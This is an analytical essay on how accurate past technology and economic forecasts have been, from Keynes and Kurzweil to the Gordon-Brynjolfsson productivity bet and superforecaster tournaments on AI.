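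Hours fell much less than he expected. American workers average about 35 hours a week over the whole year, down from about 48 in 1929. German workers average about 26, the fewest in any rich country. Some of the extra leisure came as longer schooling and retirement instead of a shorter week. About 60 percent of American adults have a job, so the average over all adults is about 21 hours. Even by that generous measure, people work more than he forecast.

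Keynes's forecasts of income and working hours were also hard to reconcile. If Americans cut their week from 35 hours to 15 and produced as much per hour as now, GDP per capita would fall to about 3.4 times its 1930 level, below his forecast range. His income forecast came close partly because Americans kept working far more than 15 hours a week.

Technology made a fifteen-hour week possible at a standard of living well above that of 1930, but most people chose higher pay instead. When hourly pay rises, people can afford more time off, but each hour off also loses them more pay, so theory doesn't predict whether they will work more or less. Keynes assumed that people would eventually have enough. The publisher's summary of *Revisiting Keynes*, a book of economists' responses to his essay edited by Pecchi and Piga, describes the people he imagined as "without the desire to consume for the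 sake of consumption". But people found new things to buy, such as foreign holidays and far more medical care. Average income also overstates how much pay a typical worker could give up for time off, because high earners receive a large share of total income.

### Electricity "too cheap to meter"

In 1954 Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter" in their homes. In the same speech he predicted an end to great famines, fast and safe travel, and much longer lives.

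Some defenders of the nuclear industry argue that Strauss meant fusion, which joins light atoms, and not fission, which splits heavy ones and powers every commercial reactor. In 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, argued that Strauss could not have named the Commission's fusion programme because it was still secret in 1954. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* that he found nothing in Strauss's papers to support the fusion reading. Staff suggestions for the speech dealt with the existing reactor programme, and the speech discussed fission.

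Strauss's later remarks also suggest that he meant fission. When reporters asked him a few days after the speech about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors, he said the day of unmetered power might be "close at hand". In August 1955, when he could first discuss fusion in public, he called it a very long-range prospect. Wellock concludes that Strauss was predicting cheap fission power but speaking only for himself, since he had told the science writers that a serious government body should not make predictions.

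Electricity companies disliked the phrase from the start. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. The objection was right, since uranium fuel now costs American nuclear plants about half a cent per kilowatt-hour, while households pay around 17 cents for their electricity. Free fuel would cut the bill of a household that used only nuclear power by about 3 percent.

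Most of the cost of nuclear power comes from building the plant. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $35 billion, against an original estimate of about $14 billion. They can generate about 17.6 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If they run for 60 years, construction would cost 3.3 cents per kilowatt-hour with free financing, or about 14 cents if lenders and shareholders need a return of 7 percent a year. Staff, fuel and power lines add to that. Older plants that have paid off their construction produce power for roughly 3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

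Strauss compared the coming power supply to water, which many households then received without a meter, usually for a flat charge. He might therefore have meant only that companies would stop counting kilowatt-hours. That is at least conceivable for nuclear power, since a finished reactor can produce one more unit very cheaply, but the flat charge would have to cover the cost of the reactor. On either reading, the promise has "so far gone unfulfilled" (Terzic 2018, *Is power ever too cheap to meter?*). The engineering did work, and fission now supplies nearly a fifth of American electricity.

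### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

Kahn, a former nuclear strategist who co-founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank, in 1961, published *The Year 2000* with Wiener in 1967. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) asked eight technologists to grade the list independently for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, on a five-point scale from 1 ("Bingo") through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?", short for "What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower.

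About 45 percent of the forecasts passed. The judges varied widely in how many they accepted and disagreed most about vague items, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit. Still, the overall figure seems fairly solid. The futurist Andy Hines, who had once worked with Albright and was surprised by the low score, rechecked the list and found that 49 percent had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25 percent had come close.

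Albright sorted the forecasts into nine groups. The judges rated about 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication as correct, but 50 percent or less in each of the other eight groups, including health, aerospace and defence. The four best-rated forecasts were inexpensive high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses for lasers. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for short periods, human hibernation for long periods, cheap missile defence, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining, excavation and power.

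Albright attributes this to a steady underlying trend in computing. Chips kept getting better and cheaper, which made new uses possible and less expensive to try. Solar panels had a similar trend, but hibernation did not.

Kahn and Wiener were probably far too confident. They wrote that one could find responsible opinion calling each innovation on their list highly likely, and that they would agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers whether they meant something weaker. But they followed the list with 25 "less likely" innovations and described those as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which allows for probabilities of up to 83 percent, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were likelier than that. A forecaster who gives 100 events a 90 percent chance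 each and sees 45 of them happen has a Brier score of 0.45, where lower is better. Giving each event a 50 percent chance would have scored 0.25.

Muehlhauser also points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same 100 items, so we have no baseline for judging how hard the successful forecasts were. A forecast that businesses would use computers widely may have seemed obvious to people in the industry.

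### Kurzweil on growth

Kurzweil is an inventor who did early work on text and speech recognition. Amodei, Altman and Musk have all cited him as an influence. He argues that each generation of technology helps people build the next one, so progress speeds up. In a January 2001 essay, he concluded from this that the US economy could safely grow faster than 3.5 percent a year, which he said the Federal Reserve was treating as the limit for growth without inflation.

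*Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, compares this claim with the official data for 2002 to 2024. Growth averaged a little over 2 percent and exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004 and 2021, which FAI attributes to the housing boom and the recovery from the pandemic, respectively. Kurzweil had also expected recessions to be shallow and short, but the one that began at the end of 2007 was the deepest since the 1930s. He left the paragraph on growth out of later reprints of the essay.

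Kurzweil's forecast was not much less accurate than the trend baseline. The American economy grew about 3.4 percent a year in the 1990s, so someone who extended that rate in 2001 would have been wrong by almost as much. Kurzweil can also reply that he described what the economy was capable of, and that the Federal Reserve may have held it back. That reply is hard to reconcile with the years from the end of 2008 to the end of 2015, when the Federal Reserve kept its interest rate near zero. Inflation mostly stayed below the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target, and growth after the recession still averaged only about 2 percent.

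In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil accepts that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s, although his theory implied that it should rise. He argues that GDP leaves out most of the value of information technology because so much of it is free. Social media, he reasons, must be worth at least as much to people as the money they could have earned in the time they spend on it. On this basis he estimates that it benefits American users by more than $1 trillion a year, while adding only about $36 billion of advertising revenue to GDP.

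Adding the full $1 trillion would not bring growth up to the forecast 3.5 percent. It was about 5 percent of American GDP around 2020, and a 5 percent gain spread over the 15 years or so in which social media grew comes to about 0.3 points a year. That would raise growth from a little over 2 percent to about 2.5 percent. The estimate also overstates the new benefit, since many of those hours replaced television, which was also free to watch and whose value GDP also mostly left out. FAI also makes the practical objection that governments can't tax benefits that never appear as income or sales.

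### Kurzweil's grades and other people's

Kurzweil's predictions about technology are more numerous and have a better reputation. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, described the world of 2009 in detail. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions and graded them himself. He also complained that critics had picked out the few failures and ignored the rest.

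Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, responded to that complaint by having outsiders grade all the predictions. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split them into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online. Eighteen people signed up and nine graded the statements, each in a different random order. A second group of volunteers, organised separately, also graded them. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, this time with 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

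| Predictions | Grader | Right | Wrong | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's for 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% correct or essentially correct | 2% | 12% partially correct |
| Kurzweil's for 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% true or weakly true | 46% | 12% undecided |
| Kurzweil's for 2009 | Second volunteer group | 30% | 57% | 13% undecided |
| Kurzweil's for 2019 | Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% | 10% undecided |

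Much of the gap comes from Kurzweil reading his predictions loosely. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as true because people carried devices in their pockets and wore iPods as pins. He marked "At least half of all transactions are conducted on-line" as correct, citing trillions of dollars in daily currency trading. Most readers would take "transactions" to mean shopping, and online sales were then only about 4 percent of American retail sales.

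He graded his economic predictions the same way. He had forecast ten years of "continuous economic expansion and prosperity" apart from occasional corrections, and graded this "Correct". His own table shows that real GDP per capita rose about 10 percent from 1999 to 2009, or slightly under 1 percent a year, around half the usual American rate. He had also predicted that the greatest gains would be in the stock market. He graded that "Partially correct", though the Dow Jones index ended the decade close to where it had started, before adjusting for inflation.

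The outside grades have weaknesses too. Volunteers may not have known about products that already existed, and they may have read vague predictions too harshly. They also gave credit for trivial statements. One volunteer marked the prediction that intelligent roads would be in use as false, then had to mark the next one, that local roads would still be mostly conventional, as true. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, in IEEE's engineering magazine, also found the predictions hard to score. But neither group of volunteers gave a score near Kurzweil's own 86 percent, and he had a reputation to protect when he graded himself.

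A score of 42 percent may still be impressive for ten-year predictions, given how specific some were. Armstrong thought it was, and judged Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. Kurzweil's growth forecast was not even partly right, although computers kept improving quickly, as he had predicted.

### Does capability outrun economic effect?

Four well-known forecasts make a biased sample. People remember "too cheap to meter" because it failed, and a modest forecast that came true would not have become a catchphrase. Wise (1976) examined a broader sample in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, comparing predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions of the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. Experts did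 little better than other people.

Part of that difference is arithmetic, because a forecast of an invention's effects comes true only if the invention arrives and then has those effects. If an invention has a 60 percent chance of arriving, and then a 60 percent chance of having the predicted effect, the forecast of the effect has only a 36 percent chance of coming true. Testing whether effects are also harder to predict in their own right means looking at inventions that did arrive. Nuclear reactors and fast, cheap computers both arrived, but household electricity did not become too cheap to meter, and American growth did not stay above 3.5 percent.

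The pattern has exceptions in both directions. Kahn and Wiener's best-rated forecast, that high-capacity communication would be inexpensive, was partly about price. Some of Kurzweil's worst forecasts were purely technical. The volunteers who graded his predictions for 2019 rejected those of fully convincing virtual touch and three-dimensional phone calls. They gave their best marks to the predictions that an underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a political issue.

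Keynes's income forecast is the most important exception, because it concerned the economy and came close over almost a century. It required growth of between 1.4 and 2.1 percent a year, which the United States had already sustained for decades. Strauss, by contrast, had no trend of falling nuclear electricity prices to extend. He inferred what households would pay from how much energy an atom could release. Keynes reasoned similarly when he forecast a fifteen-hour week, inferring how little people would choose to work from how much they could produce.

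## The dispute over computers and productivity growth

Kurzweil's growth claim seemed plausible in 2001 because American productivity was rising quickly and many people credited computers. The faster growth began in the mid-1990s and faded about ten years later. Productivity has been growing faster again since 2019, and Robert Gordon of Northwestern University and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford have a public bet on whether that will last. Gordon thinks the most important inventions are in the past, while Brynjolfsson thinks AI will start a new boom.

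### A slowdown, a boom and another slowdown

In 1987 Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Companies had been buying computers since the 1960s, yet growth in output per hour had fallen from 2.9 percent a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1 percent afterwards, according to Rogelberg (2026) in Fortune. In newer data, growth was about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995. Economists call this the productivity paradox. Few of them had foreseen the slowdown, and they still disagree about its cause.

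The economic historian Paul David suggested in 1990 that the gains from computers might just be delayed, as they had been with electric motors. Factories could buy the motors from the 1880s, but productivity did not surge until the 1920s. At first, owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and changed nothing else. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work. Later events supported David's comparison, but it did not predict when the gains from computers would arrive.

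Productivity grew nearly 3.0 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, as the Chicago economist Chad Syverson reports in an August 2026 review for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. Official forecasters did not foresee the faster growth. In early 1997 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected the economy to grow about 2 percent a year, but it grew more than 4 percent a year until 2000. But Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, suspected in 1996 that productivity was already rising faster than the official figures showed, and he resisted colleagues who wanted higher interest rates. Gordon argued in 1999 that nearly all of the improvement was in the manufacture of computers and other durable goods, but over the next few years it spread to shops and wholesalers.

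Productivity growth then fell to about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s. Gordon came closer than most forecasters, though he was too optimistic at first. In *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century* (2010), he forecast 2.05 percent a year for nonfarm businesses from 2007 to 2027. The average so far is about 1.75 percent. According to Fortune (2014), most forecasters expected GDP growth to rise to 3.0–3.5 percent within two or three years, and Gordon objected that they were ignoring weak productivity growth. He was right to object, as GDP grew about 2.4 percent a year from 2014 to 2017.

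Two years later, slow growth had become the standard forecast. Fernald (2016), an economist at the San Francisco Fed, estimated that the "new normal" for GDP growth was 1.5 to 1.75 percent a year, but noted that growth could be faster if there were another burst like that of 1995 to 2004. The economy has grown about 2.4 percent a year since.

Most of these forecasters assumed that the recent rate would continue. The Economic Policy Institute's *It makes no sense to 'nowcast' productivity growth* measures how well that works. Predicting that nonfarm productivity will grow as fast over the next five years as it did over the last five gives an average error of 0.86 percentage points. Using the last 20 years gives 0.88, and using only the last year gives 1.25. Productivity growth rarely averages less than 1 percent or more than 3 percent for long, so an error of 0.9 points is large.

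### Grantham's forecast of 0.9 percent

The investor Jeremy Grantham, who had calculated how Simon would have fared if the metals bet had run to 2011, made one of the boldest scarcity forecasts of this period. In a November 2012 letter to clients, he wrote that US real growth would average 0.9 percent a year until 2030. He expected working hours and productivity to grow slowly, and he subtracted the rising cost of resources to reach 0.9 percent. His forecast for GDP as normally measured was about 1.4 percent.

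US real GDP grew about 2.4 percent a year from 2012 to 2025. To bring the average down to 0.9 percent by 2030, the economy would have to shrink by about 3 percent a year for five years. An average of 1.4 percent would still require it to shrink by more than 1 percent a year. Growth averaged about 1.8 percent in the ten years before the letter, so a forecast that extended that trend would also have been too low, but by less than either of Grantham's figures. Employment recovered strongly after the recession, and American oil output doubled while he expected resources to become a growing burden.

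### Gordon's case that the great inventions are past

Gordon argues that inventions made between about 1870 and 1970 changed daily life in ways that can happen only once, such as bringing running water and sewers to cities and replacing farm horses with tractors. He told Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) that smartphones and apps were minor compared with having "trucks instead of horses". He also attributes the productivity boom of 1995 to 2004 to a one-time gain from installing computers, according to Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020), who summarise his view alongside rival explanations.

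On this view, the slow growth of the 2010s was a return to normal after an exceptional boom. Gordon expects AI to raise productivity, but less than electricity or computers did, because he doubts it can automate a large enough share of work. The economist Daron Acemoglu used similar reasoning to reach a low estimate of AI's effect.

A tool's effect on national productivity depends on the share of work it improves. Brynjolfsson found that an AI assistant made customer service agents up to 34 percent more productive, with the largest gains among beginners. Roughly 2 percent of American workers have such jobs. If all of them became 34 percent more productive, output per hour in the whole economy would rise once, by about 0.7 percent. A productivity boom therefore requires similar gains in many occupations, or new gains year after year.

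History supports Gordon's account of what earlier inventions did, but it can't show how large the next one's effect will be. A forecaster using the same reasoning in 1985 would have dismissed computers just before they produced a ten-year boom. Gordon could reply that the boom was short and growth fell back afterwards, as he would expect from a lesser invention.

### The J-curve

Brynjolfsson explains the delay with the productivity J-curve, an idea he developed with Syverson and the economist Daniel Rock. A company can't get much from a major new technology until it has trained its staff and redesigned its work. That effort is an investment, but statisticians mostly don't count it as one.

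Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of output a year, or $10 million in total. It has ten of them spend a year reorganising the business around AI. Sales fall to $9 million, so measured output per employee falls 10 percent. If those ten people had built a warehouse for the company instead, statisticians would have counted the warehouse as output. The next year the ten return to their usual work, and the new methods let the company produce $11 million. Measured productivity rises 22 percent, from $90,000 to $110,000 per employee, although the company is only 10 percent more productive than when it started.

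Measures of TFP are distorted further because part of the $11 million is a return on the reorganisation, just as a new machine earns a return. Statisticians never counted the reorganisation as capital, so they can't subtract its contribution and instead attribute it to better technology. Syverson reports that with earlier technologies the period of understatement could last well over a decade, and that the cumulative error could exceed 10 percent.

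Such long delays make the theory hard to refute. Syverson writes that even persistently slow measured growth would not show that AI was having no effect. A believer in the J-curve can therefore explain slow growth as investment and fast growth as the payoff. Brynjolfsson made his own forecast testable by agreeing to a bet on official data with a deadline.

### The bet on the 2020s

The two economists registered their bet on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, and the loser will give $400 to charity. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in American private nonfarm business averages more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon said growth had averaged only 1.1 percent in the 2010s, so it would have to rise by more than 60 percent for Brynjolfsson to win, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*,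 an essay by one of Brynjolfsson's business partners. In current data, the average for the 2010s is nearer 1.5 percent.

Someone could have sided with Brynjolfsson without a theory about AI, by extending the long-run trend in productivity growth instead of the recent trend, which favored Gordon. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives average growth of 2.2 percent since 1947 and 1.5 percent for the business cycle from 2007 to 2019. Gordon's own 2010 forecast was also above the threshold.

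The bet was almost exactly tied in August 2025, when investingLive (2025) reported that productivity had grown 1.8 percent a year since the end of 2019. By November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the average at 2.2 percent. Productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026) and by 2.1 percent over the year (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026).

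The bet covers ten years, and 6.75 of them had passed by the end of that quarter. The average growth at which the two would tie over the remaining 3.25 years is

(1.018^10 / 1.022^6.75)^(1/3.25) − 1 = (1.195 / 1.158)^(1/3.25) − 1 ≈ 1.0 percent

Gordon wins if growth is at or below that rate. The table repeats the calculation for each of five official releases.

| Release | Data up to | Average growth since end of 2019 | Most that growth can average afterwards if Gordon is to win |
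|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Second quarter 2025 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| January 2026 | Third quarter 2025 | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| March 2026 | Fourth quarter 2025 | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| September 2026 | Second quarter 2026 | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| November 2026 | Third quarter 2026 | 2.2% | 1.0% |

To win the bet, Gordon now needs productivity to grow more slowly than it did in the 2010s. If it grew at the 1.1 percent he cited for that decade, the final average would be about 1.84 percent and he would narrowly lose.

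Gordon could still win his bet with Brynjolfsson. Productivity was growing only 0.6 percent a year when he criticised other forecasters in 2014, and it fell 1.5 percent in 2022. The Economic Policy Institute's figures allow a rough estimate of his chances. If errors follow a bell curve, an average error of about 0.87 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1. For Gordon to win, growth would have to be about 1.2 points below its recent average, which would happen roughly one time in seven. Errors are probably larger over three years than over five, so his chances may be closer to one in five or six. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* shows a 66 percent chance that Brynjolfsson wins, but only 14 people have answered it.

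Revisions could matter if the result is close. Between January and March 2026 the average rose from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, mainly because the Bureau lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. That revision helped Brynjolfsson more than a typical year of growth would have. The wording of the bet also leaves some room for argument. It does not specify which release counts, and it refers to "private" nonfarm business, while the quarterly series includes government enterprises such as the Postal Service.

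The two men's forecasts are also much closer to each other than to Amodei's. Syverson calculates that if productivity grows 2.2 percent a year for a decade instead of 1.5, GDP per capita ends up about 7 percent higher. Earlier technologies of this importance raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two, and no economy-wide boom on record has added 5 to 10 points.

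### Brynjolfsson's estimate for 2025

Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times in February 2026 that US productivity had risen roughly 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the previous decade. He argued that the country was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase". Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026) quotes his reasoning. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its count of new jobs in 2025 by about 403,000, while GDP had grown at a 3.7 percent rate in the fourth quarter, so output had grown with fewer workers than previously counted, which means higher productivity.

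The 3.7 percent was a running estimate of where GDP was "tracking" (Fortune, 2026), and the official figure for that quarter is now 0.2 percent. In early March the Bureau put productivity growth for 2025 at 2.2 percent. It later cut this to 2.1 percent, according to the release reprinted in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. Brynjolfsson's estimate was closer to the official figures if he meant growth from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, which the Bureau first put at 2.8 percent and then at 2.5.

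Growth of 2.1 percent is still well above the average of the previous decade, but it is weak evidence that the gains Brynjolfsson described began in 2025. Productivity had grown 3.0 percent in 2024 and 2.0 percent in 2023, so growth slowed in the year he thought the gains had arrived. He had also been early in June 2021, when he and a co-author wrote that a quarter of 5.4 percent growth was probably the start of a boom, and productivity fell the next year.

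Pessimists can make the same mistake. The St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows quarterly productivity growth rates of 4.2, 5.2, 1.6, 0.8 and 1.4 percent from spring 2025 to spring 2026. A critic who saw the last figure in August 2026 could have announced that the boom was over, but the rate rose to 3.6 percent the next quarter. Forecasters also underestimated productivity growth in 2025. On Metaculus' *will the annual rate of US labor productivity growth* (2020), 38 people gave a 42 percent chance that growth would reach 2 percent that year.

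### Whether AI is the cause

Brynjolfsson could win the bet without AI having done much, because the terms cover only how fast productivity grows. Productivity jumped and then dropped during the pandemic, mostly because of which businesses were open and how fully they used their staff and equipment. It has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. Syverson doubts that AI alone started this faster growth, because AI investment was still small when it began. Workers were also changing jobs and founding companies at unusual rates in those years, which can move people into more productive work. AI may have contributed later, and Syverson considers that more plausible the longer the faster growth lasts.

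Rock, who expects Brynjolfsson to win, thinks the machine learning that companies adopted in the 2010s is the AI now affecting the productivity figures, and that generative AI is too new to be doing so. If he is right, the bet may end before chatbots and AI agents have much effect on those figures.

Spending on AI can also raise measured productivity before anyone uses AI well, because data centres and other equipment give each worker more capital. The St. Louis Fed economist Serdar Ozkan told Fortune (2026) that the data showed no meaningful rise in productivity once he allowed for capital investment. Syverson says that total factor productivity (TFP), which allows for capital, has followed the same pattern as labour productivity. They may disagree mostly about what counts as meaningful, since TFP growth has risen from 0.6 percent a year before the pandemic to 1.0 percent since.

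*Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, in The Decoder, raises the same question about investment and notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded a firm that advises companies on AI. His financial interest is a reason to check carefully his claim that AI is boosting productivity, but it doesn't affect the official data that will settle the bet.

Slow hiring is another possible explanation. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics told Marketplace, in *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), that the labour force was growing slowly and total hours were growing more slowly than in earlier years, while output stayed strong. Companies may need fewer new workers because of AI, or they may be getting more work from their existing staff. Nicole Cervi of Wells Fargo thinks the lack of job changes is holding productivity back. If job changes did cause the improvement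 after 2022, productivity growth should fade now that workers are staying in their jobs.

The cause of the faster productivity growth matters to people planning for the 2030s. According to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, the CBO first adjusted its productivity forecast for AI in February 2026, which raises the tax revenue it expects. If the faster growth came from a temporary reshuffling of jobs, the extra revenue may not arrive.

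Comparing industries tests AI's role more directly than the national average does. For each sector, Syverson compared the change in its contribution to productivity growth between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025 with the employment-weighted share of its companies that used AI in 2025. Information, finance and professional services used AI most, and mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants used it least. Sectors that used more AI improved more on average, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Much of the weakness comes from retail, where productivity rose sharply although few companies used AI. Without retail, the link is more than twice as strong, but Syverson warns against dropping an awkward case after seeing the result. Even a strong link would leave some doubt about whether AI caused the improvement, since companies that were already improving quickly may have been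 the first to buy it.

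## How accurate experts and superforecasters have been

Gordon and Brynjolfsson have made one bet with each other, and whoever wins it might just be lucky. Telling luck from skill takes many forecasts by many people, all scored the same way. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting such forecasts in the 1980s. More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, has asked experts and proven forecasters about AI.

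### Tetlock's study of expert judgement

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They answered questions about countries they specialised in and countries they didn't. Most questions offered three answers, such as whether a country's GDP growth over the next five years would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Tetlock could compare the experts with a "dart-throwing chimp", who would be right a third of the time on such questions, as Muehlhauser (2019) explains in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*

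In Tetlock's study, specialists struggled to predict better than people from other fields. They also had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of how often such events had happened, including on economic indicators. Tetlock has since rejected the common claim that the experts did no better than random guessing.

Forecasters' accuracy depended more on how they thought than on what they knew. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes were more accurate than hedgehogs, but statistical models were more accurate than both. Hedgehogs did worst on longer-range forecasts in their own field, probably because they knew enough to build a convincing story around a favourite theory. Ehrlich and Simon both look like hedgehogs, and their 1980 bet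 could make only one of them look good.

"Long-term" in the 2005 book usually meant three to five years, since few of the longer forecasts had come due by then.

### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

Some of Tetlock's forecasters had also looked 25 years ahead, and by 2022 their answers could be scored. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and forecasts from 1997 about which borders would change. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance of an event within 5, 10 and 25 years.

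Specialists in nuclear weapons did well, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 for the other participants (lower is better). They also beat a baseline that used the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for the others. Errors on the border questions also grew about two and a half times as fast as on the nuclear questions as forecasts reached further into the future.

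This is better evidence for long-range forecasting than an anecdote about one successful forecast, but the samples were tiny. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and described the test as "easy questions in a placid period of history".

The forecasts of nuclear war show that a forecaster who dismisses a rare disaster will look skilful until it occurs. In 1997, nuclear specialists on average put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5 percent, and the other forecasters put it at 13 percent. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better over the first 25 years, 0.01 against 0.06 (lower is better). Had one happened in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73.

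The participants also tended to underestimate how risk accumulates over time. If an event has a 10 percent chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance of happening within 25 years is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. Most participants whose first estimate was 10 percent or more gave figures for later dates that were below what this formula implies. The same error could affect forecasts of a growth explosion "by 2100", since a small chance in each decade becomes a substantial one over eight decades.

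### Why long-range records are so thin

Muehlhauser searched for large collections of old forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it is hard to learn much from them. Many are too vague to judge, such as a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Few forecasters stated how confident they were. The organisers of even the best-known exercises seem never to have checked the results, so the participants had little reason to try hard.

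Even precise forecasts can be difficult to grade. Muehlhauser cites one from 1972 that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It reached about 370, so the forecast was close to the actual level. But the level was already about 327 in 1972, so the forecast rise was about a quarter too large. Whether the forecast was skilful also depends on what it is compared with. Extending the trend at the time, roughly 1 part per million a year, would have given about 355, which is further off.

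The evidence is much better for short-range forecasts. A study of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms found that crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). The study also found systematic bias in some of the areas that matter most. Its questions looked hours to years ahead, so they don't cover the horizons over which people forecast explosive growth.

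Superforecasters have the same gap in their record. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2 percent in accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Others earned it through strong results on a public forecasting site. Most questions in the tournament project that Tetlock co-led looked one to six months ahead, according to Muehlhauser. Nobody has shown that skill at forecasting events months away carries over to forecasting the economy decades away.

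### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts answered the same questions. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some of the 172 questions were about events within two or three years, and others were about the end of the century. Participants worked alone at first and then in teams, and could earn money for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

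The two groups disagreed most about AI. Superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while AI experts put it at 3 percent, and months of argument did little to close the gap. Superforecasters also doubted that growth would be explosive. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 3.75 percent chance that world output would rise more than 15 percent above its previous peak in any year by 2070, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

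A few months of part-time debate may not have been enough, so the institute recruited 22 people with opposing views for a longer exchange. Its research director, Ezra Karger, who also led the 2026 survey of economists, discussed the exchange in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 20 percent, and the sceptics at about 0.1 percent. The two groups looked together for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Neither side moved much, and the participants expected that learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would close the 20-point gap by only about one point.

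The two sides had similar expectations for many near-term events but disagreed about what would follow from them, so the dispute is hard to settle with short-range evidence.

### What the resolved questions show

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute scored them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Experts and superforecasters had both badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

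| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

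It is fairer to count these four misses as one large mistake, because someone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve would probably have missed on all four. The superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four events at about 1 in 32,000 only if the events were independent, and they were not. Still, the mistake was about the subject that matters most here, and the superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, made it more severely than the specialists did.

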